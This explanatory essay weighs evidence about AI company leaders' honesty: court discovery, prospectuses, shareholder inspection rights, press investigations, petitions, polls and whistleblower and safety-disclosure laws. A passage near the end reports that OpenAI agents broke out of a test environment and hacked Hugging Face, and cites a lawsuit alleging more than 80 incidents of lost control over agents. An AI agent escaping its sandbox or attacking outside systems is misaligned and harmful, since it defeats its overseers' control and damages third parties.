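If a claim in an American civil case survives the first legal challenges, the case enters discovery, when each side can force the other to hand over documents and answer questions. A company therefore cannot choose to release only a summary. Lawyers can also take depositions, and federal rules normally allow each side ten, of up to seven hours each.

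A witness who lies under oath about something important commits perjury, which carries up to five years in prison under federal law. Prosecutions are rare, partly because the offence is narrow. In bankruptcy proceedings in the 1960s, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston answered truthfully that his company had once had one, but did not mention his own. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1973, holding that a true but misleading answer is not perjury and that the lawyer should have asked a follow-up question.

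The oath deters lies more than it deters misleading omissions. Altman's Senate testimony that he had no equity in OpenAI, for example, was true but incomplete. Documents disclosed in court are probably a stronger deterrent than the threat of prison, because a witness at a deposition often doesn't know which of his old messages the lawyer will show him.

### What Musk v. Altman brought out

Before Musk's case came to trial in the spring of 2026, journalists had reported the outline of several accusations against Altman, often from unnamed sources. In the lawsuit, named accusers testified under oath, and lawyers could ask how they knew what they claimed, which readers can rarely ask an unnamed source. Sutskever's answers to OpenAI's lawyer showed that much of his memo was secondhand.

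Musk brought the case, but discovery hurt him too. It made public his exchange with Zilis and the papers about the for-profit subsidiary, which he would almost certainly not have published himself.

One of the most revealing documents was Brockman's private journal from 2017, when the other founders were arguing with Musk over control. In one entry, Brockman wrote that saying they were committed to the nonprofit would be a lie if they changed the company's form three months later. OpenAI objected that Musk's lawyers had quoted the journal selectively, and it published longer passages.

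Brockman was writing for himself, years before anyone sued, so he had little reason to make himself look good. The entry shows he understood what would count as deceiving Musk, but it does not prove that he deceived him. OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, well over three months later. To establish deception, an outsider would also need to know what the founders told Musk after that entry and what they intended at the time.

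WilmerHale presumably read many of the same records from 2023, but a committee that supported Altman decided how much the public would learn from its review. In court, Musk's lawyers wanted the public to see whatever hurt Altman, and OpenAI's lawyers wanted the same for Musk.

### What court records leave out

Lawyers ask the questions that might win their case. Musk had to prove that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, so his lawyers had little reason to spend time on other questions, such as whether OpenAI had reported its models' test results accurately. They also picked the most damaging documents they could find. If one in 10,000 of an honest executive's messages looks bad out of context, a search through 200,000 of them would find about 20.

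Companies can also withhold confidential communications with their lawyers, a right known as privilege. Murati's accusation about the safety review depends on what OpenAI's lawyer, Jason Kwon, had told Altman. If that was legal advice, OpenAI could normally refuse to disclose it. Privilege would usually protect WilmerHale's notes of its interviews too.

Judges may also seal documents that contain trade secrets or private information. Witnesses forget, and some of the conversations the jury heard about took place as early as 2015.

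Only about 1% of federal civil cases go to trial, where the public can hear the witnesses, and many of the rest end in settlements that leave the documents private. During the first week of the trial in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Jeremy Kahn of Fortune wrote that he had expected Musk to settle at the last minute. Outsiders know much of what they do about Altman because Musk was rich enough and angry enough to continue the case.

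### A verdict about the time limit

On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors deliberated for two hours and rejected Musk's claims, finding that he had sued after the three-year time limit. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She dismissed the claims as untimely, including one against Microsoft. The Decoder (2026) reported that, according to the verdict form, the jurors answered only questions about the time limit and did not decide whether the allegations were true.

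The verdict is therefore not evidence about whether Altman is honest, because the jurors could have given the same answers whether they believed everything he said or none of it (a likelihood ratio of 1). Musk responded that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves "by stealing a charity" and that the only question was when, but no jury has found that they did.

The verdict provides slightly more evidence about Musk. A time limit of this kind usually starts when the plaintiff knew, or should have known, about the conduct he is suing over. The jury's finding therefore casts doubt on Musk's claim that Altman and Brockman acted behind his back. But it doesn't show that he lied, because people often fail to notice what they should have noticed.

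Musk had asked the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board, award damages and end the company's for-profit status. After losing, he said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle, because when the time limit for suing ran out was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. Appeals courts seldom overturn such findings. Even if he won the appeal, the judges would most likely send the case back for another trial, leaving the accusations against Altman undecided.

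Whatever the outcome, anyone can still read the transcripts and exhibits that the court made public and compare them with what Altman, Brockman and Musk say later.

### Share prospectuses

Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose a good deal even when no one sues them. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026. Anthropic (2026) filed its registration statement, which contains the prospectus, on October 26. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company sold shares at $83 each and that trading began on November 19. CBS News reports that the offering raised a record $81.3 billion.

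OpenAI confidentially filed preliminary papers for an IPO in June, so the public cannot yet read them (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying the company had a lot to do first, including on safety (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). He said the IPO window had moved to 2027 (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). If OpenAI goes ahead, it must publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors.

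Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over an important falsehood or omission in a registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has almost no defence. Its directors, and the executives who signed the document, can escape liability if they show that they investigated carefully and had good reason to believe the statement was accurate. This makes a registration statement more reliable than an interview. But because a company can be liable for an honest mistake, its liability would be only weak evidence that its chief executive had lied.

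A prospectus must also disclose dealings worth more than $120,000 between the company and its directors or executives, including those in which they have a significant indirect interest. This rule would cover the indirect interests that Altman left out of his answer to the Senate. OpenAI's prospectus should disclose any recent deals with companies in which he has a significant stake. Lawyers and reporters have so far had to piece together information about these deals.

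Prospectuses are also useful for comparison, because a company has to describe itself to investors in a fixed text. In its filing, Anthropic warns of AI systems acting on their own, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026). Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions the possibility of human extinction or a similar catastrophe only briefly and plays down the danger. If Anthropic's leaders gave legislators a much graver account than they gave investors, one audience would have reason to feel misled. But Mowshowitz's complaint is mostly about emphasis, and lawyers deliberately write prospectuses in a dry style.

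On another point, the filing matches what Anthropic had already said. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that the company will not slow AI development unless the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic gave much the same explanation in February, when it dropped its promise to pause. Telling both audiences the same unflattering thing counts slightly in its leaders' favour.

Listed companies have to file accounts every quarter. The chief executive must personally certify that he has reviewed each report and that, as far as he knows, it contains no important falsehood. Someone who knowingly signs a false certificate can go to prison. The rule makes it harder for an executive to say that he signed a document without knowing what was in it, as Altman in effect did about the clause on employees' equity. But the rule covers what matters to investors, so a company might leave out a failed safety test if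 it could argue that investors would not have cared.

### Shareholders' rights to inspect records

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where section 220 of the corporation law lets shareholders inspect a company's records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. They need a credible basis for their suspicion, but not proof. Facebook's shareholders used section 220 after the scandal over the misuse of users' data. In 2019 a judge ordered the company to produce records, which helped the shareholders sue Zuckerberg and other directors. The case went to trial in July 2025, but the parties settled on the second day, before Zuckerberg was due to testify.

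Farrow suggested to The Verge that if OpenAI goes public, its shareholders could use section 220 to demand the documents behind the WilmerHale review. They would face at least two obstacles. A committee of the nonprofit's board commissioned the review, and the nonprofit has no shareholders. Delaware also narrowed the law in March 2025, so shareholders can usually obtain only formal records, such as minutes and papers prepared for the board, and getting emails is much harder. If WilmerHale delivered its findings orally, the formal records may contain little more than the dates of the briefings.

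SpaceX's shareholders have even weaker rights. The company moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. According to The Texas Lawbook, a 2025 Texas law narrowed inspection rights and lets companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, for shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf. SpaceX was worth $1.77 trillion when it listed, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), so a 3% stake would have cost about $53 billion.

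SpaceX also requires shareholders to take some disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Until September 2025, the SEC in practice blocked companies with such a rule from listing, according to Intelligize's *SpaceX Goes Where No Issuer Has Gone Before*. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* explains that the company's bylaws ban group lawsuits and send the most important securities-fraud claims to arbitration. Claims about the prospectus stay in a Texas business court.

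Lawyers disagree about how much shareholders lose through arbitration. Adam Moskowitz, who makes his living from group lawsuits, told Fortune that arbitration overwhelmingly favours companies and removes the right to appeal. Bloomberg Government's article argues that SpaceX's rules closely copy federal litigation, include a review as thorough as an appeal, and take away only the right to sue as a group. Even a fair arbitration is normally private, so outsiders learn much less from it than from a trial.

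The Twitter investors who won their fraud verdict against Musk in March 2026 sued as a group in open court. Under these bylaws, SpaceX shareholders who accused him of similar deception would each have to go to arbitration alone, and few would have lost enough to make that worthwhile. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* said that the arrangement is untested and that someone will certainly challenge it in court. They also warned that it could leave the company with an unmanageable number of separate arbitrations.

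## Press investigations, public dossiers and reputation

Reporters can't compel anyone to testify or hand over emails. But they can ask about a leader's whole career, whereas a trial lawyer keeps to the matters in dispute. Reporters can also protect a witness who would lose their job by speaking openly. Almost everything voters believe about the heads of AI companies reached them through the press, often repackaged by campaigners.

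### What the New Yorker investigation added

Farrow and Marantz published their investigation of Altman in The New Yorker in April 2026, a few weeks before Musk's lawsuit came to trial. They described the work to the magazine's editor, David Remnick, in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. Over more than a year, they interviewed over a hundred people close to Altman and spoke to Altman himself more than a dozen times, counting the final fact check. They also obtained internal papers, including memos Sutskever and Amodei had compiled at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters describing these as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations."

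Marantz told Remnick there was no smoking gun, only a pattern that took 16,000 words to explain. Some of the incidents were trivial. Altman apparently told colleagues he was a champion table-tennis player, then turned out to be one of the worst in the office. He said he was probably joking when he made the claim.

One story about a minor incident is very weak evidence of a leader's dishonesty, but many such stories together can be strong evidence. Suppose each of 20 minor incidents is only 1.2 times as likely with a dishonest leader as with an honest one. If the incidents are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 1.2^20, or about 38, which would raise a 20% probability of dishonesty to 91%. If the 20 stories describe only four incidents, the ratio is about 2 and the probability rises to 34%. Reporters on a long investigation can find out which case applies by asking each person how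 they know.

The calculation also leaves out every occasion on which Altman told the truth. Reporters who ask about a man's honesty will mostly hear about the times he seemed dishonest. Farrow responded that he had never covered anyone about whom this complaint was so widespread, and that a majority of the people interviewed felt they couldn't rely on what Altman told them. Farrow has investigated many powerful people, so his comparison is some evidence. But nobody has published interviews that put the same questions to a hundred colleagues of Amodei or Hassabis.

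The reporters could also talk to people closer to the events. Sutskever's memo repeated a thirdhand claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out. The New Yorker reported that by 2018 several Y Combinator partners had complained about Altman to Paul Graham, the firm's co-founder, and that Graham then told people Altman was resisting leaving. Graham has publicly denied that the firm fired Altman, and says it asked him to choose between running Y Combinator and OpenAI. The accounts still differ on how willingly Altman left, which is a narrower disagreement than the one in the memo.

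Not everything in the article bears on honesty. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) divides the article's main concerns into possible fraud, safety at OpenAI and national security. The national security concerns include an early discussion among OpenAI's leaders about playing world powers, including China and Russia, against each other for access to its technology. Some staff threatened to quit over it. OpenAI says it was one of many ideas considered for a time. If the account is right, the idea was reckless, but discussing it does not show that the leaders were dishonest.

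An investigation can also clear someone. Farrow said that people across the industry repeated serious allegations about Altman's personal life as common knowledge, and that he took calls about them from officials, investors and rivals. After looking into them for months, he found no evidence for the most persistent one and concluded that it appeared to be untrue. Farrow also said Altman had seemed sincere when they discussed it, but people judge sincerity poorly, so this impression adds little to the months of checking.

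Farrow and Marantz differ somewhat on what the pattern means. Farrow thinks Altman "often believes what he is saying in the moment" and doesn't consider him a villain. If Farrow is right, some of the false statements were not lies, although nobody could safely have relied on them. Marantz was harsher about Altman's change of message on AI risk. Altman used to write that badly designed AI could wipe out humanity, but more recently he has emphasized curing cancer. Marantz said it looked as if Altman was lying either then or now. When Remnick suggested that new research might have reassured Altman, Marantz replied that Altman hadn't said so. People sometimes change their minds without explaining why, so the change of message is weaker evidence than a false statement about a past event.

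### What readers can check when sources are anonymous

Readers can compare a press report with published documents and ask whether a named witness was in a position to know. They can't check an unnamed source this way, so the report's brief description of the source matters a good deal.

The New Yorker reported, for example, that Altman told Murati his allies were "going all out" to damage her reputation. It attributed this to "someone with knowledge of the conversation" and added that Altman did not recall it. The reporters know who the source was, but readers can't tell. It could be Murati herself, which would make the account firsthand testimony from an interested party. It could also be someone she told that evening, or someone who heard about it a year later, which would make it gossip.

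These descriptions also tend to get lost when people retell a story. On the radio, Farrow described a meeting at which Altman accused Dario and Daniela Amodei, then still at OpenAI, of working against him, and named another executive as his source. The executive came in and denied it, and Altman then denied having said it. Farrow attributed this account to someone who was there. The article attributes Altman's denial, the most damaging part, to "one person briefed on the exchange", who may not have been in the room. A listener would reasonably have given the story more weight than a reader of the article.

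People say things anonymously that they would not say publicly. In early 2026, OpenAI announced a deal with Amazon on the same day that it reaffirmed Microsoft's exclusive rights to provide certain models. According to Farrow, Microsoft executives told him privately that the two announcements plainly conflicted, while the company said publicly only that it understood OpenAI knew its legal obligations. The private account is probably closer to what the executives thought, but no named person is accountable if it is wrong, and Microsoft had a commercial reason to complain.

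Readers also can't tell how much the hundred interviews overlap with other evidence. Some of the people interviewed may have testified in court weeks later, and Murati's sworn testimony also addresses one of the article's allegations, that Altman deceived executives about a safety review.

### How fact-checking and libel law affect what gets printed

The New Yorker's fact-checkers go back to sources and to the subject before publication. Farrow has said that the first meeting to settle the text of the Altman article lasted nearly eight hours and covered every sentence. The process gave Altman a chance to answer each accusation before others read it, which Sutskever's memo did not. But a checker can usually confirm only that a source said something and that any documents agree. Checking won't settle a disagreement between two people about a private conversation that neither recorded.

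American libel law gives a magazine some reason to be careful. Under the Supreme Court's 1964 decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan* and later cases, a public figure who sues has to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or had serious doubts about it. Printing an accusation that its own checkers disbelieve is therefore a large risk for a magazine, much larger than making an honest mistake.

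The law also protects opinions that nobody could prove false. "I never trusted him" is therefore safer to print than "he lied to me about the safety review in October", although the second statement is far more useful to an outsider. If there is little evidence for a specific accusation, a cautious lawyer may prefer the general version.

English law is harder on publishers than American law. They normally have to prove that a damaging statement is true, or show that they reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind from London, so British newspapers may have left out things about him that an American magazine would have printed about Altman. A scarcity of critical stories is weak evidence of a leader's integrity in any country where publishing them is expensive.

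A leader's decision not to sue over a damaging story is weak evidence that the story is true. A libel suit would let the publisher demand his emails, and an honest leader might well put up with a false story to avoid that.

News outlets can also have a financial interest in the companies they cover. Condé Nast, which owns The New Yorker, has a licensing deal with OpenAI, as Remnick told his listeners. If the deal had any influence, it presumably made the magazine gentler with Altman, so it's no reason to discount the criticism.

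### The OpenAI Files and AI Lab Watch

Two nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files* in June 2025, which they called the most comprehensive collection to date of concerns about OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture. Nolan (2025) reports in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that the collection drew on legal complaints, social media posts, press reports and open letters, and that news organisations had already published much of the material. OpenAI did not reply to her request for comment.

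The two groups wanted to change how OpenAI was run. Their collection, like Samin's list of complaints about Anthropic, can't show how often the company's leaders behaved well. It gave people who had followed the company closely little reason to think worse of Altman. For anyone else it was a convenient index, best used by reading and judging the source of each entry.

Several press reports can rest on a single remark. In 2023 Sutskever said he didn't think Altman was the person who should have his finger on the button for artificial general intelligence. Karen Hao reported this in The Atlantic, Nolan repeated it in her article on the Files, and Farrow and Marantz quoted it in The New Yorker and again on the radio. All four accounts give the same opinion from one man, though a reader who came across them all might feel that the case against Altman was growing.

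The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman assessed AI companies' safety practices on the website AI Lab Watch. In 2024 he added a page listing what he called integrity incidents at all the leading companies. He asked for suggestions when he announced it in *New page*, and one reader proposed adding Nanda's disclosure of his secret agreement with Anthropic. The list therefore depended partly on what Stein-Perlman and his readers happened to hear about.

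Another reader noticed how short the Google DeepMind section was and asked how much that meant. Stein-Perlman thought its brevity counted slightly in the company's favour, but warned that he lived in the San Francisco Bay Area and that the people around him knew more about Anthropic than about companies elsewhere. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic make more public commitments, which is good in itself but gives them more to break. He knew of no incidents at xAI, apart from matters personal to Musk, because the company never talked about safety, and he told readers not to infer from this that xAI was trustworthy.

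The length of a list of broken promises can be misleading. Suppose one company makes 40 promises and breaks four, while another makes two and breaks one. The first company's list is four times as long, but it keeps 90% of its promises and the second keeps half. xAI later set itself a public deadline and missed it.

Stein-Perlman originally meant to compare the companies but gave up because he had little confidence in his overall judgments, especially any he could justify to others, and feared readers would give too much weight to the length of each section. He had probably spent more time on the question than almost anyone outside the companies, so a confident ranking from someone who has spent less should make readers suspicious.

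### A thousand signatures against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, *The MisAnthropic Statement* declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company." The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company uses "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges." The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

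In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) sets out the organisers' charges that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI but presents it to investors as an advantage, that in February it dropped its commitment to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

These charges differ in how much they bear on honesty. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. A company that discloses a danger and proceeds anyway may be reckless, but it hasn't hidden the danger. Anthropic announced and defended the February change, so the word "quietly" doesn't fit it. The word better fits the May 2025 narrowing of a security standard, which appeared in the policy's list of changes.

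The charge about lobbying could be the most serious for Anthropic's honesty, if the company told legislators one thing and the public another. A draft bill that Anthropic had written leaked in October, and Mowshowitz compared it with the proposed law on which it was modelled. He found the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. The draft supports the view that Anthropic sought rules it could accept. To show deceit, a critic would have to compare it with the company's public statements about what it wanted.

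The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). But signing required no first-hand knowledge of Anthropic. Anyone could sign through a form on the website, and none of the 90 or so people named there is described as a current or former Anthropic employee. They include mathematicians, novelists and a former prime minister of Nepal, who presumably know of Anthropic's conduct from the same articles as everyone else. If the organisers reached 100,000 people, and 1% of them signed because they distrusted Anthropic for reasons unrelated to its leaders' honesty, the statement would have 1,000 signatures even if those leaders had never lied.

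Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argued that the signatories disagree on almost everything but recognise this danger. Their differences make the statement somewhat more credible, because no single ideology or commercial interest can explain all the names. But people with opposite complaints can sign the same text, so the signatures don't show that they agree on what Anthropic did wrong. Someone who wants AI development to stop can object to the racing, while someone who wants it to go faster can object to the "self-serving regulation" that the statement also mentions.

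Some of those involved also have ties to xAI, a competitor. Igor Babuschkin, who signed, co-founded it, and Hendrycks has advised it. Two others, Mikhail Samin and Tyler Johnston, had compiled similar cases before. Samin wrote the one against Anthropic a year earlier, and Johnston's Midas Project helped to produce *The OpenAI Files*. Johnston has criticised both companies, which makes him hard to dismiss as a partisan of either.

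The organisers' account of their own role deserves the same scrutiny. In its press release *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety said it had "joined a rare coalition". Six days later, it said in its newsletter that it had led the statement. Both can be true, but someone who read only the press release would have thought the coalition had formed without the Center.

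An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety and that "we remain true to our vision", but didn't address the three charges. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company had responded similarly to another critic in September, claiming the "strongest safeguards" and calling for a lawful way for the industry to pace its releases. A dishonest company could have given the same replies as an honest one.

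One signatory, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more specific accusation elsewhere under his online name, So8res. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) writes that the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Soares says Amodei began talking about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic over safety, and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. He adds that Coxon rejected that account almost immediately.

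Coxon is the best authority on what worried him, so Amodei was probably wrong about it. Amodei may have misread Coxon's resignation statement, or he may have known better and wanted to reassure viewers. Anyone can watch the interview, read what Coxon had published by then and form a view, so this exchange is better evidence about Amodei's candour than the thousand signatures, though still not strong.

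### Polls and the biases of reputation

Opinion polls draw on far more people than any petition, but the respondents know even less about the leaders. In February 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that 42% of American adults viewed Musk favourably and 54% unfavourably. For Zuckerberg the figures were 25% and 67%. Pew measured whether people liked these men, not whether the men tell the truth.

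The answers depended heavily on politics. Among Republicans and people who leaned Republican, 73% viewed Musk favourably, compared with 12% on the Democratic side. Both groups could read the same court rulings about his tweets, so the gap can't come from evidence about his honesty. Poll respondents have almost never met the people they are rating, but they can report how the news they follow has led them to feel.

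Success also distorts reputation. In 1994 the management researchers Brad Brown and Susan Perry studied Fortune magazine's survey of America's most admired companies, in which executives and analysts scored firms on qualities including responsibility to the community. The scores depended heavily on each firm's recent financial performance. In the same way, admiration for a successful AI product could easily raise opinions of its maker's honesty, and a falling share price could lower them.

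Dislike of an AI leader can do similar damage, and competitors can encourage it. Farrow said he and Marantz had obtained dossiers on Altman from intermediaries of Musk, some of whom Musk had paid. Musk declined an interview, though his intermediaries answered some questions. Farrow thought the false or poorly supported personal claims made it harder for people to see the better-founded criticism. When several well-connected people repeat a damaging story about an AI leader, they may all have heard it from the same competitor.

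Press attention is also very unequal. Altman has faced a trial and a 16,000-word investigation, and reporters have followed Musk for two decades. English-language readers know little about how Liang Wenfeng treats his colleagues at DeepSeek, and censorship limits what Chinese journalists can publish about a company the government values. If Liang has a cleaner reputation abroad than Altman, that is mostly because few people have investigated him.

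A leader's reputation can also change because the standard has changed, even when nobody has learned anything new about the leader. Farrow described Altman's dismissal as a test of whether the people who control AI need more integrity than other executives. He thinks Altman's return helped to spread the view that such scruples had no place in a race with so much money at stake. Investors who adopted this view could think better of Altman without rejecting any of the accusations against him. People can also weigh the same facts differently. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with bold stands taken at considerable sacrifice, finds other conduct deeply disappointing, and says that a person's view of the company depends on which parts they care about most.

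Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows believe Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". Even if they are right, this is weak evidence about the integrity of Anthropic's leaders. A company with honest leaders could still be the most likely to cause a disaster if it had the most capable systems.

### What reputation is good for

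Despite these problems, reputation holds information that appears nowhere else. People don't sue over a broken promise to return a call, or write to a regulator because an executive gave two colleagues different accounts of a meeting. But the hundreds of people who deal with a leader over 20 years each notice a few such things and tell others. A researcher deciding whether to join a company will probably learn more from asking five people who have left it than from watching every interview its chief executive has given.

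A leader's reputation is most useful as evidence when it comes from independent, firsthand witnesses. A former supplier and a colleague from a previous company together provide better evidence than two members of the same research team. A leader's reputation among strangers is much weaker evidence, however many of them there are.

Reputation also gives leaders a reason to behave well. In 2008 Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin published a study of 585 American companies that regulators had accused of falsifying their accounts. They estimated that the companies lost more than seven times as much through damaged reputation, in the form of lower expected profits, as through all legal penalties combined. AI companies also depend on trust, because they need investors, customers, and researchers who could easily work elsewhere. Farrow and Marantz say that OpenAI recruited some of its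 best early staff by presenting itself as the responsible alternative to Google. But the value of a good reputation also gives leaders a reason to fake one.

A simple model shows when the incentive works. Suppose a leader gains *G* from a deception, that others discover it with probability *q*, and that discovery costs him future trust worth *R*. Self-interest keeps him honest only if

*q* × *R* > *G*

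If *R* is $30 billion and *q* is one third, he has no reason to deceive anyone for less than $10 billion. Nearly everything an executive does in an ordinary year involves less than that, but a deception that won control of a technology worth trillions would gain him more. And if winning meant that he no longer needed investors, customers or staff to trust him, *R* would fall towards zero, and fear for his reputation would no longer deter him from deceiving anyone. Marantz thinks Altman, Amodei and Musk may already see the contest as one in which "anything is worth doing to win".

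## What governments can demand and how other industries test character

A leader who no longer needed the trust of investors, customers or staff would still be subject to the law. Governments can compel answers, punish false ones and protect employees who report what a company would rather hide. They have used these powers over AI companies mostly to learn about models, whereas in banking, gambling and defence they also examine the people in charge.

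### Who may report what, and to whom

Laws in America and Europe protect some people who report an AI company to the authorities, but they differ in whom they protect and what those people may report.

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority over the employee or the problem | In force since January 2026 |
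| New York's Labor Law, section 740, alongside the RAISE Act | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | A suspected breach of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body | Section 740 in force; RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, former workers, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and directors | A breach of the EU's AI Act | The company or a public authority; the public in limited cases | Has covered the AI Act since August 2026 |
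| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Security failures, breaches of federal law and neglected dangers involving AI | Congress, federal authorities or a superior | A bill in a Senate committee |

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Under this law, a safety engineer could therefore report a chief executive for hiding a model's ability to help make biological weapons, but usually not for lying to staff about a team's computing budget.

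*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to SB 53 for narrowing who qualifies for whistleblower protection. One amendment removed contractors, according to a California Legislature committee analysis. An accountant who came across an incriminating email would not qualify either. But California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, and SB 53 confirms that this covers breaches of SB 53. The gap mainly affects people who want to report a danger that breaks no law.

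Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also let the employees covered by SB 53 report anonymously inside the company, and must give those who report monthly updates on any investigation. Officers and directors see the reports each quarter, but the company may withhold a report from any officer or director accused in it. This helps someone who wants to report a chief executive, though the investigators may still work for the chief executive. An employee who claims retaliation has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

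New York's RAISE Act has the same revenue threshold for its heaviest duties. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the state's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A National Law Review account lists bans on retaliation and knowingly false statements, but it describes the act before the governor signed the final version in March 2026, so employees would need to check the final text before relying on either ban. Section 740 is broader than SB 53 and already applies.

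The EU directive protects the widest group of people. It also lets them go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, but little is publicly known about its use. An engineer in San Francisco could report through it, but a European court could do little for her if she lost her job. British law separately protects Google DeepMind's staff in London who report crimes, breaches of legal duties or dangers to health or safety, and it voids any contract term that would prevent such a report.

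Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the federal bill in May 2025. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* explains that a worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and double their lost pay. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* shows no action since the Senate referred the bill to a committee. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

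### The ban on false safety statements

SB 53 forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Companies with revenue above $500 million also may not mislead about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

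The law covers most of the conduct in the earlier example of a model that failed a biological-weapons test twice before passing. If the chief executive mentions only the pass, her statement could be misleading, though a court would have to decide whether the failures were material. If a deputy wrongly assured her that the test was complete, she has a defence only if it was reasonable to believe him. The company can't quietly stop running a test that its framework requires, because it must follow the framework and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It can still drop the test openly, as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

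Only California's attorney general can enforce the ban, and the company pays at most $1 million per violation. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. If the chance of being caught is one in three, a $1 million fine deters only deceptions worth less than about $333,000, and avoiding a week's delay to a major model could be worth far more.

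The EU's penalties are much larger. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences such as giving it misleading information on request. A hypothetical company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. If the chance of being caught were the same, that fine would deter deceptions worth up to $500 million.

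Companies may respond to such bans by saying less about danger, which would leave outsiders with fewer statements to check. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published version.

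### What California learned from OpenAI

California has already used older powers to learn more than OpenAI had told the public. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served the company with an investigative subpoena on September 30 and sued it on November 16. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), his complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

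The difference could mean that OpenAI hid two-thirds of the incidents, but it may have found some of them later or given investigators minor cases that nobody would expect it to publish. Its honesty depends mostly on whether it led the public to believe that 27 was the full number. If the complaint is right, OpenAI did give the higher number to officials with a legal right to ask, which counts slightly in its favour.

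Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. A company spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations. The lawsuit names the OpenAI Foundation and the business as defendants, but no executives.

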